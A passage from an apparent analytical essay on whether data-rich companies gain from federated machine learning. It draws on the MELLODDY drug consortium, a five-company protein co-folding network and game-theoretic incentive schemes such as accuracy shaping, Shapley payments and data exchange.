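The most useful missing test would evaluate models on data from each unit's own later production. Machines age, suppliers change and products are replaced, so a model that does well on past recordings may do worse next year. A joint model might cope better with such changes because the partners' data cover more conditions, which could give a data-rich plant a reason to join even if it gains nothing today. Roche's comparison on compounds it measured later is a good example of such a test.

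Such a test would need to be large. In the tool-wear experiment, errors on single cuts had a standard deviation of about 23 micrometres. If the two models' errors were independent, plant A would need roughly 2,500 cuts before its small gain from sensor data exceeded two standard errors. Testing both models on the same cuts would reduce the number, because they tend to fail on the same ones. But cuts made with the same tool resemble each other, so the plant would also need many tools, and with data from that many worn tools it would need partners less.

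## What drug-company consortia measured

The MELLODDY project, which involved ten drug companies between 2019 and 2022, was a larger test than most factories can run. Each company compared the joint model with its own local model. The companies were independent rivals that treated their laboratory results as trade secrets. Their archives averaged about 2.1 million molecules, so all ten were data-rich by the standards of the manufacturing experiments, and their own models were already useful.

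### Shared features, private predictions

Drug companies test molecules in assays, laboratory tests that each measure one effect, such as how strongly a molecule blocks a particular protein. A model trained on the results can predict them for molecules that nobody has tested. According to *MELLODDY*, the project's main scientific paper, the companies' data included more than 2.6 billion results for over 21 million molecules in more than 40,000 assays. Most of these results came from quick screens and were used only as extra training data. The main predictions were based on about 100 million measurements, mostly from assays that test a molecule at several concentrations, as Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues (2022) explain in *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery*. Even so, the companies had tested far less than 1% of the possible pairs of molecule and assay.

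Two companies may study the same protein, but they rarely follow the same protocol, so their numbers are not interchangeable. A single joint model would have had to average answers to different questions. The companies therefore shared only the first layers, which they called the trunk, and kept private output layers, or heads. With one hidden layer, the network makes a prediction in two steps:

h = σ(W₀·x)

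ŷ = W_k·h

Here x is the molecule's fingerprint, a list of about 32,000 entries that record which chemical fragments it contains. The shared weights W₀ and a simple non-linear function σ turn the fingerprint into a list of features, h. Company k's private weights W_k turn the features into ŷ, which holds one prediction for each of the company's assays.

In every training step, each company sent the server only its change to W₀ and kept its change to W_k private. The platform also let companies share a head for standard tests, such as the safety panels that contract laboratories sell to all of them.

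Each company masked its updates with random numbers that cancelled out when the updates were added together. Without the masks, anyone who saw a single company's update could tell with more than 90% accuracy whether a given molecule was in that company's training data.

By default every data point counted equally, so the companies with the most data had the most influence on the trunk. The project also tried weighting the companies more equally, but the joint model was worse.

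### What the ten companies gained

The companies set aside 20% of their data for testing and trained on the rest. Chemists often make dozens of near-identical variants of a molecule, so a random split would have left close relatives of the test molecules in the training data. To avoid this, the companies kept chemical families together, according to *Paper comment*, a blog post by a researcher who had once worked under the project's leader. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* explains that the companies could not compare structures with each other because the structures are secret. Each company had to sort its own molecules by a common rule.

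Averaged over its assays, every company's joint model was better than its own. Oldenhof and colleagues express the gain as a share of the distance to a perfect score:

gain = (joint score − own score) / (1 − own score)

The typical gain was 4% for classifying molecules as active or inactive and 2% for predicting the size of an effect. The first gain is in the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a model finds most of the active molecules with few false alarms. The second is in R², the share of the variation in the measurements that the model explains.

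These gains are small in absolute terms. A review, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, puts the companies' own classification scores between 0.6 and 0.8 and their R² between 0.3 and 0.4. A model that scores 0.70 and closes 4% of the distance reaches 0.712, and an R² of 0.35 rises to 0.363. The same percentage can also represent unequal gains. A 4% gain adds 0.008 for a company that starts at 0.8 but 0.016 for one that starts at 0.6.

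On average, joining let a company's model learn from ten times as many molecules. This closed 4% of the model's gap to perfect performance, whereas it would have closed 68% if the gap were inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data. Part of the gap comes from noise in the laboratory measurements, which more data can't remove, and the other companies' results came from different assays. Predictions kept improving as the project added data, including the quick screens, but *MELLODDY* describes the return as saturating.

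The gains were markedly larger for pharmacokinetics (how the body absorbs, distributes and breaks down a drug) and for safety tests. These effects probably depend more on general properties of a molecule, such as how well it dissolves in fat, than on its fit with one protein, so another company's measurements would be relevant even if its drugs have different targets. Good pharmacokinetic data are also scarce, because researchers have to measure in cell cultures and live animals. In their review of 54 studies, *Gaps in AI-Driven Pharmacokinetic Property Prediction for Early Drug Development*, Tomin, Bodaghi-Namileh and colleagues (2026) recommend federated learning to address such shortages. Even a company with millions of molecules can be short of such data, so the larger gains fit the theory that a data-rich participant gains most where its own data are thin.

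An average over thousands of assays can hide losses on some of them. To address this, the platform let each company compare the joint model with its own on each assay, using data set aside for that purpose, and keep the better one. Oldenhof and colleagues call this model fusion. It is a sensible approach for a data-rich company because the joint model only has to do better on some assays to be useful. The project left out assays with too few results for proper training and testing, so its figures provide little evidence about the rarest measurements.

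### Confidence on unfamiliar molecules

A company's test data cover only the kinds of molecules it has already studied. The company cannot use them to measure what the joint model has learned from chemistry that other companies explored, which is where a data-rich company might gain most. The partners therefore also measured the models' confidence, which requires no laboratory results for the new molecules. *Conformal efficiency as a metric for comparative model assessment befitting federated learning* (2022) describes the method. A conformal predictor gives each molecule a set of possible labels, chosen so that the set contains the true one in, say, 95% of cases. The set may be just "inactive" for a familiar molecule but "active or inactive" for an unfamiliar one, which does not predict its activity. Conformal efficiency is roughly the share of molecules that receive a single label.

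Published figures for the gain in conformal efficiency differ, partly because they come from different stages of the project. The partners reported an interim median of 5.5%, with a maximum of 9.7%. For the final models, Oldenhof and colleagues give a typical increase of 10%, while the cancer review gives a median of 12%. The 10% figure is the safest of the three to use because it comes from the project's own account of its last run.

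Confidence is weaker evidence than accuracy. The 95% guarantee holds only if the new molecules resemble those the company used to calibrate the predictor, which is most doubtful for chemistry the company has never explored. *Paper comment* reports that most of the newly confident predictions were "inactive". Such predictions help a company discard candidates more than find them.

Cloud computing for the final year cost a modest $1.19 million, or about $119,000 per company. Staff time probably cost more, because every company had to convert its data to a common format and have its security experts review the platform. A mistake by one company could also mean extra work for all the others.

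### Whether the largest contributors gained

Andrew Buchanan, a former principal scientist at AstraZeneca, one of the ten companies, said that those who put in a little data got more out of the project than those who put in a lot. "If you put a lot of data in, you didn't get much out," he told Amsen (2026) in *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*. The cancer review reports that all ten partners saw modest improvements. The project's final report to the European Union, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, also records an improvement at every company.

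Both accounts can be true, since "not much" still means some gain. No company's average got worse, so none suffered a loss like that of the plant with the better cartridge photographs. The results cannot show whether larger companies gained less, because Oldenhof and colleagues plot the spread of gains across the ten companies without names or sizes, and the platform anonymised the scores. *Paper comment* puts the largest gains at 12.5% for classification and 4.8% for R², two to three times the typical ones. If Buchanan is right, the companies with the largest gains were small contributors, but the figures do not identify them.

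Theory supports Buchanan's view. In the pooling formula, the participant with more data gains less, and MELLODDY's size weighting meant the largest companies learned partly from a trunk they had shaped themselves. However, Oldenhof and colleagues report that all ten companies saw benefits on pharmacokinetic assays and on assays still in use, and that all ten aimed to use the models in their own work. Those plans are weaker evidence than scores, but a company that had gained nothing would have had little reason to make them.

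Most likely, the largest contributors gained a little, mainly on assays where they had few results of their own, while smaller rivals gained more. A plot of each company's gain against its number of measurements would show whether this is right without revealing any molecules, although with ten points, the companies could recognise one another.

### Five companies train a model of protein structure

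Drug companies have since reported much larger improvements from co-folding models, which predict the three-dimensional structure of a protein together with a small molecule attached to it. They are trained mainly on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of more than 240,000 structures. Only about 10,600 of these contain an approved or investigational drug, according to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*. Apheris runs this network of nine drug companies and supplies its software, so it has a commercial interest in good results.

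Five of the members (AbbVie, Astex Pharmaceuticals, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda) further trained OpenFold3, an open-source co-folding model, on 20,167 of their private structures. Each company trained on 16 processors in its own secure environment for close to a month. A server combined their models after every ten training steps and waited for the slowest company in each round so that all five contributed equally. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* adds that the companies first agreed on data formats, quality thresholds and a rule for setting test structures aside.

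Unlike MELLODDY's companies, these five could all use one model. An assay result depends on the protocol, but a molecule's position in a protein doesn't depend on which company measures it, so the five companies' data should be more consistent. They tested the model on 1,056 private structures that they had held back from training. An interface counts as good if the model closely reproduces the contacts between protein and molecule, and a pose counts as correct if the molecule's atoms lie within two ångströms (0.2 nanometres) of their measured positions.

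| Model | Good interfaces | Correct poses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFold3 before joint training | 35.6% | 28.9% |
| Average public model | 38.4% | 32.2% |
| Joint model of the five companies | 52.1% | 46.8% |

The figures come from Apheris' *Insights into the unknown*, except those for the average public model, which come from its *Superior drug discovery models, built on federated data*. The best public model was about ten percentage points behind the joint model, a difference too large to be chance with more than a thousand test structures.

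For a company with thousands of structures, though, the right baseline is a local model, OpenFold3 trained further on the company's own structures, rather than a public model. Apheris reports that the joint model also beat every model trained on a single company's data, but its summary gives no scores for those models. The figures are also totals over all five companies' test structures, and for any one company, about four fifths of those came from the other four.

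That matters because each company's own model probably does best on its own kinds of protein. Suppose one company's model gets 55% of the interfaces right on its own structures and 42% on the others', and its structures make up a fifth of the test set. Its model would score 44.6% overall, well below the joint model's 52.1%. But if the joint model also scores 52.1% on that company's structures, the company would do better with its own model in daily work. Nothing in the published figures suggests that this happened, but they don't rule it out. Ewen Callaway's September 2026 news report was headlined "Drug firms' secret data supercharge AI protein models", which is fair for the group as a whole.

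Results for each company would be less precise. If the test structures were divided evenly, each company had about 211, and two models with independent errors would have to differ by roughly ten points to exceed two standard errors. Testing both models on the same structures reduces the difference needed. A company that wants to know its own gain would need to hold back more structures for testing than the joint test required.

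The companies know more than they have published, because each could compare the joint model with its own. Three of the five, AbbVie, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson, have since joined AstraZeneca in a second project, AISB Bind, which will predict how tightly molecules bind to proteins. Their return is encouraging, though a company may also take part to watch its rivals or to share the cost of a new method.

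None of the five companies was data-rich compared with the others. Each had several thousand structures, about 4,000 on average. Including the 10,600 public structures that contain drugs, an average company would have had about 14,600 relevant structures alone and had about 30,800 with its partners. Doubling the data helps an average member, but a company that already had 20,000 structures of its own would have increased its data by a much smaller proportion. Weighting the five companies equally would also have given its data less influence than their quantity justified.

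Apheris says the participating companies own the weights of the joint model, and a *Nature* report quoted in Human Progress' *Drug firms are building their own version of AlphaFold* mentioned no plans to release the model beyond them. Amsen, by contrast, expected the training to improve the public tool for everyone. If the model stays with the members, a data-rich company keeps its lead over firms outside the network, even if its partners inside catch up.

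### A data-rich company that chooses its partners

Eli Lilly, one of the largest drug companies, set up its own platform, TuneLab, instead of joining an arrangement among equals. TuneLab gives other companies access to some of Lilly's machine learning tools in return for letting Lilly train the models on their data. The first tools cover how the body handles a molecule, whether it is toxic and whether a candidate can be manufactured. Partners get good models immediately, and Lilly gets updates that may improve them.

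Lilly also decides who takes part. It received more than 600 applications after the 2025 launch and had accepted about 50 by April 2026. Aliza Apple, who leads TuneLab, told Amsen that the company interviews applicants and assesses the rigour of their science. Lilly thus tries to address the problem of the clean and the noisy plant by keeping poor data out, rather than having a server reduce their weight after they arrive.

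Apple describes better models as the project's whole purpose, but Amsen gives no measure of how much Lilly's models have improved. A rough calculation shows how widely the gain could vary. Suppose a company has 500,000 measurements of some property and each of 50 partners adds 2,000, so its data grow by a fifth. If the error falls with the square root of the amount of data, it drops by 9%. If it falls as slowly as in MELLODDY, where ten times the molecules closed 4% of the gap to perfect performance, the extra data close only about 0.3% of that gap. In that case, Lilly would gain mainly if the partners work on molecules unlike its own. Choosing partners one by one lets Lilly look for such differences, which may matter more than the number of measurements the partners bring.

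Judging by the number of applicants, small firms seem to value access to a large company's models highly. In a joint project among equals, it is hard to pay participants according to their contributions when masks hide each one's updates, whereas in TuneLab the data-rich company sets the terms of entry.

Another initiative, FAITE, has included only large companies. Five of them, including Amgen, are testing whether federated learning can improve models for biologic drugs such as antibodies. Marti Head of Amgen told Amsen that companies generate these data under different conditions, with different assays and formats, so models do not carry over well between organisations. These differences are a reason to want partners' data, but also to expect that it will not match a company's own. The pilot was still running in April 2026, with no results published.

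### Making new data together

Ola Engkvist, a computational chemist at AstraZeneca who worked on MELLODDY, doubts that more elaborate federated learning is the best next step. In Amsen's article, he suggests that companies might do better to generate new data together and publish them, because he sees the diversity of the data as the bottleneck. Existing archives mostly cover molecules relevant to well-studied diseases and contain too few failed experiments. Joint training combines what the ten companies have already measured, so it cannot add results from experiments that none of them ran.

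AstraZeneca has joined LIGAND-AI, a project that follows this approach and is led by Pfizer and the Structural Genomics Consortium. According to EMBL's *Powering drug discovery through AI-ready protein–ligand data*, its 18 partners will measure how small molecules interact with thousands of human proteins and publish the results. OpenBind, led by Britain's Diamond Light Source research facility, is measuring and publishing the structures of proteins with molecules attached and how strongly those molecules bind.

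In MELLODDY, according to the project's report to the EU, the companies put in most of the discovery data they had built up over decades. In an open project, a data-rich company keeps its archive to itself and helps pay for new measurements. All partners measure to one standard, which removes most of the worry about a partner's old and unreliable records. Each company can still train on the public data and its own archive together, so a data-rich company keeps its advantage. However, competitors who paid nothing can use the new data too.

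A third option is to pool raw data in areas where companies hardly compete. *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models* describes a European project, eTRANSAFE, in which drug companies shared information from more than 10,000 safety studies and then explored sharing raw toxicity data to build joint models. MELLODDY's gains were largest for safety tests and pharmacokinetics. If companies also guard these data least, a data-rich company could pool them and keep its results on particular drug targets out of any collaboration.

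The open projects are still small. OpenBind's first release, in May 2026, contained images of 699 compounds bound to a single virus protein, with binding strengths for 601 of them, according to the University of Oxford's *OpenBind releases first open dataset and AI model for drug discovery* (2026). In August it added an open co-folding model and 717 new structures for testing such models, according to Colbert's *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery* (2026). The five companies trained on 28 times as many structures, from many different drug programmes. But OpenBind hopes eventually to reach half a million with the help of other facilities, about 25 times the five companies' combined total. If it comes close, two companies with 4,000 private structures each would have much less to gain from training on each other's data.

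## Who supplies the data when everyone receives the model

The comparisons so far took each participant's data as given, but producing data costs a plant money. It has to run inserts until they wear out, measure them and label the recordings, and sharing the results may reveal something about its process. How much it is willing to spend depends on what it would receive anyway. If every participant gets the same joint model whatever it contributes, some will free-ride, contributing little or no data. The participants whose data is cheapest to produce then pay for a model that everyone uses.

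### Two plants that pay for their samples

Return to the lifetime example, with two plants that have the same true average (b² = 0) and measure equally well (s² = 10). Each decides how many lifetimes to measure, and each tries to keep its own loss low:

loss = s²/M + c·m

M is the number of samples in the pool, m is the number the plant collects itself, and c is the cost of one sample in the same units as the error. One plant records tool changes automatically at a cost of 0.001 per sample, and the other measures by hand at 0.004.

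A plant working alone minimizes its loss by collecting √(s²/c) samples. The low-cost plant therefore collects 100 samples and has a loss of 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20, while the high-cost plant collects 50 and has a loss of 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40. The low-cost plant is data-rich in the sense that it has more samples.

If the plants pool all their data, one more sample lowers the error by about s²/M², whoever collected the rest. Another sample is worth its cost to the low-cost plant until the pool holds 100, but to the high-cost plant only until it holds 50. The low-cost plant therefore still collects 100 samples, and the high-cost plant collects none. This is the only Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no participant can do better by changing its own choice alone. The high-cost plant's loss falls from 0.40 to 0.10, while the low-cost plant's stays at 0.20, so any cost of joining, such as a contract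 or a security review, would leave the low-cost plant worse off.

Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, prove that when everyone receives the model and all participants' data are equally useful, the pool ends up with exactly as much data as the participant with the cheapest data would have collected alone. Nobody else contributes, however many participants there are. They call this "catastrophic free-riding". A task too expensive for any single participant also stays unsolved, because nobody has a reason to start. They give the example of a law that forces makers of self-driving cars to share their driving data, which might lead the companies to collect less.

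The two plants' combined loss still falls from 0.60 to 0.30, and no division of the work could bring it below 0.28. Larger groups fall further short of the best possible outcome. Ten low-cost plants would do best with a pool of 316 samples, but they would still collect only 100 between them.

Free-riding is less severe in industry than in this example for two reasons. Many data-rich companies have already paid for their recordings, so c covers only cleaning, labelling and the risk of exposure. The plants also differ from one another. Suppose that b² is 0.25 and that each plant blends the other's average with its own, using the best weights. The low-cost plant's measurements are then a poor substitute for the high-cost plant's own, and in equilibrium the low-cost plant collects about 87 samples and the high-cost plant about 34. Their losses are 0.187 and 0.335, so this time the low-cost plant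 gains as well. A data-rich participant can thus benefit more from a partner with somewhat different machines than from an identical one, because the different partner has to keep measuring.

A participant in federated training can also pretend to contribute. According to *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (2025), a review, a free-rider can send back the model it received, with or without a little added noise, or send the difference between the last two joint models. Training usually still converges, but the joint model gets worse. The group can detect some free-riders. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) scores participants from their updates alone. In tests with one free-rider among five participants, the scores identified it with high accuracy from the middle of training onwards, but less well early on. Detection would not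 help the low-cost plant, though, because its partner stops measuring but fakes nothing.

### A model whose quality depends on the contribution

Karimireddy and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no money. In accuracy shaping, the server gives each participant a model whose quality depends on how much data that participant supplied. Let m* be the number of samples a plant would collect alone. For the lifetime example, the server announces that a plant contributing m samples will receive a model with the error

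- s²/m, if m is at most m*
- s²/m* − (c + ε)·(m − m*), if m is between m* and a limit m_max
- s²/M, if m is at least m_max

Up to m* samples, the plant receives a model only as good as its own data could produce, and it would have collected that many samples anyway. Beyond m*, each further sample improves the model by slightly more than the sample costs, because ε is a tiny positive number. At m_max, the promised model is as good as the full joint model, so the server cannot offer a better one.

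In the example, the low-cost plant now collects 160 samples and the high-cost plant 90. The model trained on all 250 has an error of 0.04, compared with 0.10 and 0.20 when each plant trains alone. The table shows the high-cost plant's options when the low-cost plant contributes 160, leaving out the tiny ε.

| Samples it contributes | Error of the model it receives | Cost of its samples | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
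| 50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 70 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 90 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

If this plant contributes 70 samples, the pooled data could produce a model with an error of 0.043, but the server gives the plant a model with an error of 0.12. The ε makes contributing 90 samples very slightly better for the plant than contributing any smaller number, so free-riding disappears.

The plants' losses are 0.20 and 0.40, the same as without cooperation. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that this always happens under their rule. The rule turns the whole benefit of cooperation into more data, and so yields as much data as any individually rational arrangement can. That makes sense for a government that wants safer cars, because the public gets the better model. It is a poor offer for a data-rich company deciding whether to join, which would no longer subsidise a free-rider but would collect 60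 more samples and be no better off.

The same threat works with lower demands. Suppose the two plants must contribute the 100 and 50 samples they would have collected alone, and receive the joint model in return. A plant that contributes less gets a model trained only on its own data. The pool then holds 150 samples, and the losses are 0.167 and 0.267. Both plants gain, and neither can do better by contributing less. Existing networks that require roughly equal contributions use a cruder version of this quota.

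These rules assume that the server knows what a sample costs each participant. If the low-cost plant claims a cost of 0.004, accuracy shaping asks each plant for only about 85 samples and the low-cost plant's loss falls to 0.144, so it gains by lying. When the server doesn't know the costs, Karimireddy and colleagues request less data from participants that report high costs and give them a weaker model, to make lying less attractive. A low-cost participant may still do better than it would by training alone, because the group has to reward it for reporting honestly.

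Their theory also assumes that all samples are equally useful, that everyone knows how accuracy rises with the amount of data, and that participants contribute all the data they collect. Without the last assumption, a plant could withhold some of its data and use it to improve the weaker model it receives.

### Whether anyone would accept a weakened model

Companies may object to an arrangement that deliberately hands out bad models, but if costs are known, no participant receives one. The threat of a weakened model leads every participant to contribute enough to receive the full joint model.

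But the threat has to be credible. Once the joint model exists, giving it to everyone costs nothing, and a manufacturer may not want to punish a supplier whose parts it depends on. Karimireddy and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the server always carries out the rule it announced and that participants cannot renegotiate. In industrial federated learning, the participants usually choose the server and write the rules themselves, so only a contract could make the threat credible.

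Because federated averaging sends out the joint model in every round, a free-rider could keep a late version and ignore the weakened final one. Huang, Karimireddy and Jordan (2023), in *Evaluating and Incentivizing Diverse Data Contributions in Collaborative Learning*, suggest running the training in encrypted software or in secure hardware that reveals only the final result. They also extend accuracy shaping to participants that care about different parts of a population and find that excessive free-riding can occur there as well, so the effect of heterogeneity in the lifetime example does not hold in general.

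The server can easily weaken a model by training it on only part of the data or by adding random noise to the finished model. *Self-Interested Agents in Collaborative Machine Learning* (Vijayan and Low, 2024) adds noise to avoid training a separate model for each participant. To give the high-cost plant an error of 0.12 instead of 0.043, the server adds a random number with a variance of 0.077 to the joint estimate.

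### Paying for contributions

A group can also give everyone the best model and have those who contributed little pay those who contributed a lot, but it then needs a way to measure contribution. Zeng, Zeng and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey of Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* that many poor samples may not improve the model at all, so a sample count is a bad measure. Two better measures are based on the accuracy of the models that different groups of participants could train.

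Suppose participant A can train a fault detector to 80% accuracy alone, while B and C can each reach 60%. A reaches 84% with either B or C, B and C together reach 66%, and all three reach 86%.

The leave-one-out value is the accuracy the joint model would lose without a participant. It is 86 − 66 = 20 points for A and 86 − 84 = 2 points each for B and C. The Shapley value credits each participant with its average added value over all orders in which the group could form:

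| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 80 | 4 | 2 |
| A, C, B | 80 | 2 | 4 |
| B, A, C | 24 | 60 | 2 |
| B, C, A | 20 | 60 | 6 |
| C, A, B | 24 | 2 | 60 |
| C, B, A | 20 | 6 | 60 |
| Average | 41.3 | 22.3 | 22.3 |

The Shapley values add up to 86, the accuracy of the joint model, while the leave-one-out values add up to only 24. B and C each have a leave-one-out value of 2 because each can largely replace the other, although together they raise A's accuracy by 6 points. Their Shapley values are higher, but much of the difference comes from the 60 points credited to either one when it joins first. If guessing gives an accuracy of 50%, the group should count only the points above 50. The Shapley values are then 24.7, 5.7 and 5.7, and A's share of the total rises from 48% to 69%. The participants need to agree on this starting point before training.

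A may not gain even if it receives a large share of the revenue. Suppose the group sells the use of its model for €1,000 per point of accuracy and divides the €86,000 by Shapley value. A receives €41,300, but it could have earned €80,000 with its own model. Dividing the money by leave-one-out value gives A €71,700, which is still less than it could earn alone. The Shapley value was designed for something that a group can divide, but a model doesn't have to be divided because every participant can use all of it.

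Counting the gains from joining is better. If each participant uses the joint model in its own plant, A gains 6 points and B and C gain 26 each, 58 in total. A and one partner would gain 28 together, and B and C without A would gain 12. The Shapley values of these gains are 24.7 for A and 16.7 each for B and C. At €1,000 per point, B and C should each pay A about €9,300. A's gain then rises from €6,000 to €24,700, and B and C still gain far more than they could without A. If the participants are willing to pay each other, a data-rich participant can therefore profit from sharing even when its own model hardly improves.

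Some groups cannot use money, for legal or practical reasons. Rachael Sim and colleagues proposed rewarding participants with models instead, with better models for those that contribute more. *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (2025) describes this approach and measures contribution by relative instead of absolute improvements. However, if B's model had to be worse than A's in strict proportion to their Shapley values, its accuracy would be 86 × 22.3/41.3 = 46%, less than the 60% that B reaches alone. With the square root of that ratio, B would get 63% and would have a reason to stay.

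### Payment rules and bad labels

Huang, Ke and colleagues (2022), in *Incentivizing Data Contribution in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, studied how payment rules affect participants whose data differ in quality. They gave each of five participants 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class dataset, and replaced some labels with wrong ones. The joint model's accuracy rose with the amount of data, with diminishing gains, and fell as the share of wrong labels grew. When about 20% or more of the labels were wrong, accuracy eventually fell with further training because the model began to fit the wrong labels. At 50%, this decline started after 15 rounds.

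They then calculated how much data each participant would choose to contribute. Contributing more raised the total profit from the joint model but also the participant's privacy cost. The profit could be split equally, in proportion to each participant's number of correctly labelled samples, by leave-one-out value or by Shapley value.

With an equal split, participants contributed the same amount whatever the quality of their data, so those with clean data had no reason to supply more. Under the other three rules, the two participants with clean data contributed at least as much as the three with wrong labels. Leave-one-out tended to produce the most accurate joint model but relied on few contributors. When all five participants had equally good data, three contributed nothing, because once two had supplied enough, a third would have added little accuracy and earned little money.

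The results support paying for measured contributions, with some reservations. Training a model for every possible combination of contributions would have taken 10²⁰ runs, so Huang and colleagues estimated the accuracies with a formula fitted to a few experiments. The proportional rule also requires the group to know how many labels are wrong. More important for a data-rich participant, the study compares contributions and joint accuracy but does not compare what each participant earns with what it could have earned alone. A participant with clean data might therefore contribute the most and still be worse off for joining.

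### Many models and copied data

Calculating exact Shapley values requires a model for every possible group of participants. Three participants need seven models, ten need 1,023, and twenty need more than a million. Leave-one-out needs only eleven models for ten participants. Zeng and colleagues describe ways to approximate the Shapley value, such as sampling only some of the joining orders. The server can also store the updates from the joint training and combine those of each group afterwards, which avoids training from scratch. This is impossible when masks hide the updates, as in MELLODDY. Zeng and colleagues warn that the calculation can also leak information, since it shows how well particular groups of participants do together.

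Small values are also hard to measure. In the example with A, B and C, B's leave-one-out payment is based on a difference of 2 points. If the group tests its models on 1,000 independent cases, the standard error of such a difference is about 1.6 points, so B's payment would depend largely on chance.

Participants can also manipulate the payments by copying their data. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) gives a simple case. Two sellers offer identical data, and each has a Shapley share of 1/2. If one of them adds a copy under another name, there are three equal sellers, and the cheat collects 2/3 of the money. In the fault-detection example, suppose B registers a second plant with the same recordings. The joint model stays at 86%, but the Shapley values change:

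| | A | B and its copy | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the copy | 41.3 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| With the copy | 36.3 | 32.0 | 17.7 |

*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) reports the same effect in an experiment with images of handwritten digits. The honest party's Shapley value fell as the other party added copies, and a different measure of a group's value removed the advantage of copying.

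Leave-one-out payments discourage copying, as Huang and colleagues expected, because copied data hardly improve the joint model. If B has a copy in the group, removing either one changes nothing, so B's payment falls from 2 points to zero. They expected the same of Shapley payments, but *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that, when returns diminish and copies add nothing, a participant can raise its total Shapley payment by copying its data. A company is easier to identify than an anonymous seller, so it may struggle to pass one plant off as two. It can inflate its sample count much more easily, and may do so by accident if it cuts its recordings into overlapping windows.

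In *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*, Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026) keep the Shapley value but judge each dataset on test cases the participants don't know in advance. For the type of model they study, they prove that participants do best by submitting data that reflect what they really know. But the group has to find such test cases first.

### Working together year after year

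Organisations usually train together more than once because their data change, so they can make later cooperation depend on earlier contributions. Zhang, Ma and Chen (2021) model this as a repeated game in *Enabling Long-Term Cooperation in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*. In a single round, the organisations that value accuracy highly compared with their computing costs use all their data, at most one uses part of its data, and the rest free-ride. Zhang and colleagues look for an agreement in which some free-riders contribute and every organisation does better than it would under single-round behaviour. If any organisation breaks the agreement, all of them return permanently to that behaviour.

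Such an agreement holds if the participants care enough about the future. Let δ be the weight a participant gives to next year's loss compared with this year's. It will keep its promise if

δ ≥ (loss when cooperating − loss when cheating)/(loss when punished − loss when cheating)

Suppose the two plants agree to contribute 100 and 50 samples every year, and this time the only punishment for cheating is the end of the partnership. The low-cost plant's loss is 0.167 if it cooperates. If it cheats by collecting only 50 samples, its loss is 0.15 that year and 0.20 every year afterwards, when it trains alone. It therefore cooperates if δ is at least 0.33. The high-cost plant gains more from cheating, since contributing nothing for a year would cut its loss from 0.267 to 0.10. Its loss from training alone would then be 0.40 a year, so it cooperates only if δ is at least 0.56. Most companies put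 more weight than that on next year's profits, so the agreement should hold if both plants expect it to continue. A fixed end date weakens the agreement because neither plant has anything to lose by cheating in the last year, and if both know this, they have no reason to cooperate the year before either.

If the punishment were a return to unrestricted sharing, as Zhang and colleagues propose, the high-cost plant would have a loss of 0.10 every year and would welcome it. Their agreement works because many free-riders start contributing at once, and each benefits from the others' data. Participants who already used all their data also gain, because the pool grows at no extra cost to them.

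In their simulations, cooperation reduced the number of free-riders among 200 organisations from 137 to one. With 181 organisations, it increased the data used for training by 82%. Industrial groups are much smaller, and free-riding was less common in small groups even without cooperation. The simulations also assume that every organisation has 10,000 samples, that computing is the only cost that rises with the data used, and that all organisations can see how much the others contribute.

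### Exchanging data without money

Plants can also trade data for data. Under the rule that Hakim, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (2026), in *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms*, propose, each pair of participants exchanges samples one for one, up to the smaller of the two amounts they have collected. Every sample the high-cost plant measures then brings it a second one from its partner, which halves the price. It therefore collects 35 samples and ends up with 71. The low-cost plant receives 35 samples and measures another 65 to reach its usual 100. Both do better than alone:

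| Arrangement | Samples collected, low-cost + high-cost | Loss, low-cost | Loss, high-cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each plant alone | 100 + 50 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| Everyone receives the joint model | 100 + 0 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Accuracy shaping | 160 + 90 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| Quotas of 100 and 50 | 100 + 50 | 0.167 | 0.267 |
| One-for-one exchange | 65 + 35 | 0.165 | 0.283 |

One-for-one exchange and quotas are almost equally good for the low-cost plant. With quotas, it gets a more accurate model for the same effort. With the exchange, its model is no better than before, but it measures 35 fewer inserts. It also keeps about 30 samples to itself under the exchange, so its model stays more accurate than its partner's.

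Hakim and colleagues prove that their rule has an equilibrium in which no participant can be made better off without hurting another. Participants also have no reason to misstate their costs if the group can enforce the recommended contributions. Without enforcement, a participant can get others to collect more by understating how much it is willing to collect, then add samples of its own. The rule also treats all samples as equal, so a plant with a precise microscope would be exchanging good measurements for bad ones, and it may not be able to tell how bad they are.

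With more participants, the exchange should also be core-stable, meaning that no group would rather leave and trade among themselves. *On the Theoretical Foundations of Data Exchange Economies* (Akrami, Garg and colleagues, 2024) shows that when sharing costs nothing, there is always an exchange that is both core-stable and rewards participants in proportion to their contributions. *On the Existence and Complexity of Core-Stable Data Exchanges* (Song, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) adds a cost for sharing. In this second model, as in federated learning, the raw data stay with their owner.

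A core-stable exchange provably exists if extra data bring diminishing returns and each further share costs at least as much as the one before. Without these conditions it may not exist. In one example with three participants, data are useful only if the owner shares nearly all of them, and sharing with two partners at once has a very high cost. If nobody shares, two participants have reason to start. If two share, one of them would rather trade with the third. If all three share in a ring, one has a cost greater than its gain. Recordings of a rare fault could create a similar problem, since they may be useless until a plant has nearly all of them.

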